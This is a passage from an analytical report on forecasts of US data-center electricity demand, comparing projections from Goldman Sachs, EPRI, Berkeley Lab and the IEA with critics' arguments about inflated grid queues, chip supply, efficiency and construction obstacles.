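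The analysts count 60% of the capacity scheduled to open, which is less than the historical rate of 72%. They expected 11.5 GW to open in the last three quarters of 2026, while the historical rate would have given 13.8 GW (calculated). Many late sites eventually open, so part of the reduction only moves capacity into a later year. The analysts name shortages of labor and equipment as the most common causes of delay, and allow for developers who apply in several regions but build in only one.

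Goldman's summary calls the additions of 13.6 and 36.3 GW "scheduled", but they appear to be the amounts left after the discount. The 2026 figure nearly equals the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW forecast for the rest of the year. If the 2027 figure is also half the original schedule, developers were planning to open about 73 GW that year (calculated), more than eight times what they opened in 2025.

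The 66 GW figure is 70% of capacity at the end of 2027, so it is best read as the load at that point. Sustained for a full year, that load would amount to 578 TWh, more than Davenport's 2024 bull case for 2030. If the load rises steadily, use during 2027 would be about 470 TWh (both calculated), a level Berkeley Lab's Reference Case does not reach until 2028. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 250 TWh, somewhat above the IEA and Berkeley Lab estimates, so Goldman's commodities team starts from a higher level and also expects faster growth.

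The forecast also differs from others within the bank. In February 2026 Goldman's equity analysts expected about 95 GW of US capacity in 2030, and three months later the commodities team expected that much by the end of 2027. The two teams may define capacity differently, but a difference of about three years is large. The equity team also raised its forecast in September.

Outside evidence on delays is mixed. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, reports that the research firm Sightline Climate found about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may be late or never open. That is close to Goldman's historical data, in which 28% missed their dates. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, argue that people exaggerate the delays. They count more than 24 GW of data centers due in 2027 that are already in advanced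 construction at just 40 campuses.

Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells the database behind this worldwide count. It forecasts about 50 GW of new capacity globally for 2027. Goldman's 36 GW for the US alone is nearly three-quarters of that (calculated), so the bank's forecast is far from cautious even after the discount.

### The November 2026 update

In November the commodities team extended its forecast and said another 52 GW could open in 2028. *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026), a report on the note by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, adds that developers have not started building about half of that capacity. The average project is also getting larger, from 16 megawatts (MW) in 2020 to 49 MW in 2028.

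In the update, Goldman raised its forecast of 2026 additions to 18 GW, about a third more than the 13.6 GW it expected in May (calculated). Business Standard reports that capacity and demand had grown by nearly 30% in the year to date, which is about 13 GW when measured from the end of 2025 (calculated). Developers had therefore almost reached the May forecast by late November, but would need to open about 5 GW more by the end of the year to reach 18 GW (calculated). The discount for 2026 looks roughly right or slightly too large.

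There is less evidence for 2028. Wei, Struyven and Dart say a data center typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits. At that pace, developers would have to start work on the remaining half by about the middle of 2027 to open it before the end of 2028. High spending could shorten construction to as little as a year, but the analysts also warn that policy changes after the midterm elections could slow growth.

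The press accounts leave unclear whether the 52 GW already includes a discount. If all of it opens and the forecast for 2027 still holds, US capacity would be about 151 GW at the end of 2028, and demand at 70% utilization would be about 106 GW. If only half opens, demand would be about 88 GW (all calculated). At 106 GW, demand would nearly reach the equity team's 108 GW two years early.

### Location, timing and actual use

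Project lists are most useful for showing where demand will grow. In May 2024 EPRI applied its national growth rates equally to every state. Indiana had few data centers, so even in the highest scenario they used only 0.48% of the state's electricity in 2030. In the medium case of EPRI's 2026 forecast, which counts actual projects, their share is over 20%. Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon, Wyoming and Arizona also pass 20%. In Virginia the share rises from about a quarter today to around 40% in the low case and nearly 60% in the high case.

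The lists are also fairly informative about the next two years, since a site that will open by then is usually under construction or about to be. But trackers disagree even about how much capacity has already opened. ACEEE, an energy-efficiency research group, reports that US capacity grew by 13.1 GW between August 2024 and July 2025. The Goldman team counts only 6.4 GW added in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025.

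The list of projects for later years changes quickly. In the main Texas grid operator's area, planned and unfinished capacity tripled from 9.3 to 29.3 GW over the same twelve months, according to ACEEE. EPRI stops its scenarios at 2030 because later growth will probably depend on projects that developers haven't yet announced. EPRI's October 2026 guidance for utilities, *DCFlex Deliverables*, says that requests for grid connections give useful early information about scale, timing and location, but the requested capacity alone is not a reliable guide to future load.

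The hardest thing to learn from a project list is how much electricity a site will use. New data centers fill up over several years, and most never reach their stated maximum. A change of ten percentage points in utilization shifts the Goldman commodities team's 2027 forecast by 9.5 GW (calculated), more than all the capacity the team counted as opening in 2025.

Virginia has some of the few public measurements of data-center demand. EPRI reports that data centers in Dominion's territory had about 5 GW of nominal capacity in 2023, while their combined metered demand peaked at about 3.1 GW. At 70% utilization, their average load would have been 3.5 GW (calculated), higher than the actual peak.

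## The case that the forecasts are too high

Critics give several separate reasons for thinking these forecasts are too high, but few of the reasons apply to all four forecasts. Many critics are writing about the forecasts that electric utilities make for their own territories, which add up to far more growth than Goldman projected in 2024.

### Duplicate requests for grid connections

Utilities and grid operators keep queues of requests for grid connections. The Texas queue grew from about 48 GW in 2023 to more than 474 GW in 2026, according to Reuters' *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026). That is over four times the 108 GW that Goldman now expects for the whole country in 2030. Data centers made up almost 90% of the Texas queue in June, according to Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*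 (2026). Reuters also found more than 700 GW of requests across parts of the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South, over ten times industry estimates of current US data-center use.

Developers will almost certainly never build most of the data centers for which they have requested power. A request costs little, and an early place in the queue can decide who gets power first. Stanciuc explains in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (2026) that a developer may therefore apply for several sites and build on only one. A former Google engineering director, quoted in London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), said there were five to ten times more requests than data centers being built.

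Requests for power shrink when utilities ask data-center developers for money. Exelon, which owns several large eastern utilities, lost 40% of its likely data-center demand after it tightened its collateral rules. American Electric Power (AEP) had 190 GW of requests in 2025 but customer commitments for only 24 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global (2025). Utility executives estimate a much smaller shortfall. In a Capgemini survey covered by IANS's *AI-driven data centres make power demand prediction harder* (2026), they said 19% of requests never materialize. AEP's gap isn't directly comparable with that figure, because it includes developers that may still sign contracts.

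None of this directly affects Davenport's 2024 forecast, because Goldman's analysts worked from server shipments and computing workloads. Berkeley Lab and the IEA don't use queues either. Utility forecasts are the most vulnerable to these problems, followed by lists of planned projects. EPRI and Goldman's commodities team both use such lists, but they count only part of the planned capacity.

Demand could still grow very fast even if the queue is inflated. If developers built a tenth of the 700 GW by 2030, they would add 70 GW of capacity, compared with the roughly 45 GW that Goldman's commodities team counted at the end of 2025. At 50% utilization, the new sites would use about 307 TWh a year. Adding the IEA's estimate for 2025 brings the total to about 530 TWh, a third more than Goldman's 2024 forecast (all calculated). This is only a rough guide because some of the requests are for other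 kinds of customer or for later years.

Grid operators have begun to correct their own demand forecasts. The Texas operator, ERCOT, says its forecasts are wrong because of the influx of data centers, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). PJM, the largest US grid operator, has made a fairly small cut so far, lowering its forecast of peak demand in summer 2027 from about 164 to 160 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026).

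### The supply of chips

London Economics International (LEI), a consultancy, tested utility forecasts against the number of chips the world can make. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, commissioned the study. LEI added up data-center forecasts from grid operators and utilities covering 77% of US electricity demand, using the low end of any range. The total was 57 GW of growth from 2025 to 2030. LEI then estimated how much power each AI chip needs, including cooling, and how many chips manufacturers could supply.

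LEI found that the world's new chips could support only 63 GW of data-center growth over those six years. US data centers would need more than 90% of those chips, although the US accounts for slightly less than half of global chip demand. LEI concluded that developers were requesting service for more data centers than they planned to build.

If the US received half of the world's supply, it could add about 31 GW. Goldman's 2024 base case adds about 26 GW of average load between 2024 and 2030, and the IEA's projection adds about 28 GW, so both roughly fit within LEI's limit. Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, at 52 GW, exceeds it. All of these figures are calculated.

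The limit is doubtful, however. LEI assumed that chip output would grow 10.7% a year, which it considered generous because the chip industry had averaged 6.1% over the previous decade. The AI chip segment is growing much faster than the industry as a whole. In Berkeley Lab's forecast, annual shipments rise about 18% a year from 2024 to 2030 (calculated), and the average chip also draws more power. The US could also receive a larger share of new AI chips than its share of existing demand.

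In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) at the consultancy Grid Strategies found that utilities' five-year forecasts of growth in peak demand had risen from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025. Data centers accounted for about 90 GW of the 2025 figure. Market analysts expected data centers to add about 65 GW at most, so the utilities' data-center forecast was probably about 25 GW, or 40%, too high.

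The 65 GW figure comes from a mid-2024 projection by the investment bank TD Cowen, which was based on chip shipments and predated the large increases in technology companies' spending. It still implies more electricity use than Davenport's forecast. If the 65 GW is peak demand, and the new data centers average 80% of their peak, US use would reach about 680 TWh in 2030. If it is grid-connection capacity with 50% utilization, the total would be about 510 TWh (both calculated from the IEA's 2025 estimate). Wilson, one of the lead authors, told Utility Dive that significant growth was still likely to arrive as forecast.

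Goldman's equity analysts, Berkeley Lab and the IEA allow for limited chip supply to some extent, since they start from forecasts of shipments. A chip shortage would make their estimates too high only if those shipment forecasts are too high. Goldman's September 2026 figure of 108 GW is the hardest to reconcile with limited chip supply. If it is an average load, US data centers would add about 82 GW between 2025 and 2030 (calculated), more than LEI thought the whole world's chip supply could support.

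### Efficiency and the record of earlier forecasts

Forecasters have overestimated computing's electricity use before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark P. Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could need half of it within a decade. Researchers at Berkeley Lab, including Jonathan Koomey, found the underlying estimates about eight times too high. In 2014, data centers used about 60 TWh, or less than 2% of US electricity. The comparison isn't exact, because Huber and Mills also counted office computers and network equipment.

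A more careful forecast was also too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency, using work by Berkeley Lab researchers, told Congress that data centers' electricity use could rise from 61 TWh in 2006 to more than 100 TWh in 2011 if existing trends continued. The researchers had counted servers, much as Berkeley Lab does today. Use grew much less because the recession slowed server purchases and companies learned to run more work on each server. This is better evidence for the critics than the *Forbes* article, since it shows that a sound estimate of current use can still lead to a poor forecast.

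Koomey, who now runs a research firm, has applied the lesson to AI. In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (February 2025), he and two colleagues named efficiency, uncertain demand for AI services and manufacturing limits as the main unknowns. They expected new factories, electric vehicles and buildings to add much more to US electricity demand than data centers. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet argue that many recent assessments of AI lack rigor. In *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (2026), Koomey says that only one of four major Ohio utility areas has seen significant growth in recent years, and that many states have seen none.

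Koomey accepts that data centers are growing and objects mainly to exaggeration and false certainty. He and Eric Masanet both co-wrote Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, whose lowest projection for 2028 was higher than Goldman's forecast implied. His point about location is also compatible with fast national growth. The IEA estimates that US data-center use rose by 41 TWh in 2025, only about 1% of the country's electricity (calculated). An increase of that size, concentrated in a few states, would hardly show up elsewhere.

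In January 2025 many investors briefly agreed that efficiency gains would outweigh growth in the use of AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an AI model that performed about as well as leading American ones, and had reported very low training costs. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and shares in the power producers Constellation and Vistra fell more than 20%. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, countered that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

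Events since then favor Nadella's view. Technology companies raised their spending, and US data-center electricity use grew about 22% in 2025, calculated from either the IEA's or Berkeley Lab's figures. Energy Intelligence notes that efficiency can make larger models and wider use affordable, so total demand need not fall. Berkeley Lab's estimates of data-center electricity use also more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, while chips became far more efficient.

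The energy used by each chatbot query is also disputed. In 2024 both Goldman and EPRI quoted 2.9 watt-hours (Wh) for a ChatGPT query, about ten times as much as a Google search. The researcher Alex de Vries had derived that number in 2023 by dividing an outside estimate of ChatGPT's daily electricity use by its daily queries. In February 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical query. That August, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh, based on measurements in its own data centers.

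The old figure is therefore about ten times too high for an ordinary query today, but correcting it hardly affects the forecasts. A billion queries a day would use 1.1 TWh a year at 2.9 Wh each and 0.1 TWh at 0.24 Wh (calculated), while US data centers use more than 200 TWh a year. Goldman and EPRI quoted the old figure as an illustration and did not calculate their 2030 totals from it. The energy used by a median text prompt is also a poor guide to the energy used by training, video or long tasks that AI agents carry out.

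Efficiency matters more for the ordinary computing in Goldman's 2024 model than for AI, because demand for storage and business software may respond less to falling costs. For the whole sector, the IEA's High Efficiency Case reduces data centers' worldwide electricity use in 2030 by only 8% (calculated). Forecasts diverge much more over longer periods. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites scenarios of 1,800 to 5,000 TWh by midcentury and a competing analysis in which computing's share of world electricity peaked more than a decade ago.

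### Who gains from a high forecast

Under traditional US regulation, a utility earns a return on the power plants and lines it builds, and its customers pay for them. LEI argues that this gives utilities little reason to doubt a developer's request. If the data center never opens, other customers may have to cover much of the cost. Some utilities limit this risk by charging large customers for at least 50% to 85% of their contracted capacity, and regulators can refuse to let a utility recover the cost of imprudent investments. A forecast that is too low is also risky, because a power shortage can cause blackouts (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, 2026).

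Goldman discloses conflicts of interest and utilities fund EPRI, so both may have a financial motive to forecast high demand. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton suspects that the most extreme scenarios are more useful for getting press coverage than for predicting consumption.

These incentives are a reason to check the forecasts, but they don't show that Davenport's forecast was inflated. Berkeley Lab and the IEA have no comparable financial stake, and both expect higher electricity use in 2030 than she did. A shared bias could still enter through the shipment forecasts, which rely partly on server manufacturers' stated production plans.

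### Obstacles to construction

Forecasts of electricity use can be too high even if they correctly predict demand for computing, because developers may be unable to build enough data centers. Public opposition has become a serious obstacle. In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale data centers, according to Inside Climate News. On August 3, the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data center in the state's queue and a halt to new connections until the audit was finished. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that this could delay 49.8 GW of data-center load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

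Equipment is scarce as well. LEI reported in 2025 that a large gas turbine took about three years to arrive and that large transformers took three years on average, sometimes five. The head of NextEra Energy, a major power producer, said the cost of a gas plant had tripled since 2022, to $2,400 per kilowatt. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, but they still need turbines or other generating equipment. Wilson and colleagues cite data showing that only 9% of planned data centers include on-site generation, though those projects make up a third of planned capacity.

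The largest uncertainty may be whether AI will earn enough to justify the spending on it. Big technology companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on AI data centers in 2026, according to Reuters. Microsoft slowed or paused some early-stage projects in 2025, including three data centers in Ohio, but said it would continue to grow strongly. If several large companies cut their budgets at the same time, chip orders would fall, and every forecast that relies on chip orders would be too high.

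These obstacles are the best reason to think Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is too high, because that figure, unlike the IEA's, makes no allowance for them. Davenport and colleagues underrated the shortage of equipment in 2024, but their demand figure was also much lower. Forecasters have mostly kept raising their estimates despite the opposition. BloombergNEF raised its 2035 forecast by 83% (Gearino 2026, *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*).

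### The forecasts against estimated use

The first part of Goldman's 2024 forecast can now be checked. The table shows the forecast's path, calculated by working back from 398 TWh in 2030 at 15% annual growth.

| Year | Goldman's 2024 path (calculated) | Later estimates of US use | Estimates above Goldman's path (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 172 TWh | 183 TWh (IEA), 192 TWh (Berkeley Lab) | 6% to 12% |
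| 2025 | 198 TWh | 224 TWh (IEA), about 234 TWh (Berkeley Lab, calculated) | 13% to 18% |
| 2026 | 228 TWh | about 250 TWh (BloombergNEF's share, calculated), about 315 TWh (Goldman's commodities team, calculated) | about 10% to 38% |

The 2026 figures are the least certain. The lower one, about 250 TWh, is based on BloombergNEF's estimate, reported by Gearino, that data centers use 5.9% of US electricity today, and assumes the country uses roughly 4,200 TWh a year. The higher one assumes that demand rises steadily from 31 GW to 41 GW during the year, as Goldman's commodities team forecast in May. For 2025, *AI for AI* (2026) estimates "more than 200 TWh", which is lower than the estimates in the table and roughly matches Goldman's path.

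All of these numbers come from models, because few operators publish metered data. Smith and colleagues treat 2024 as their last historical year because their main shipment data covered only the first three quarters of 2025. They have already lowered their estimates for earlier years. The IEA and Berkeley Lab share much of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

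Still, Goldman's path could have been too high so far only if the errors were large and all in the same direction. The IEA's estimate for 2023 was only about 5% above Goldman's starting figure (calculated), and the gap has since widened, so a low starting point explains only part of the later difference. To reach 398 TWh in 2030, use would have to grow about 12% a year from the IEA's 2025 estimate, roughly half the 2025 growth rate (calculated).

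If the 108 GW in Goldman's newest forecast is an average load, US data-center electricity use would have to grow about 33% a year from 2025 to 2030, compared with about 22% in 2025. If it is capacity at 50% utilization, 16% a year would be enough. All these growth rates are calculated.
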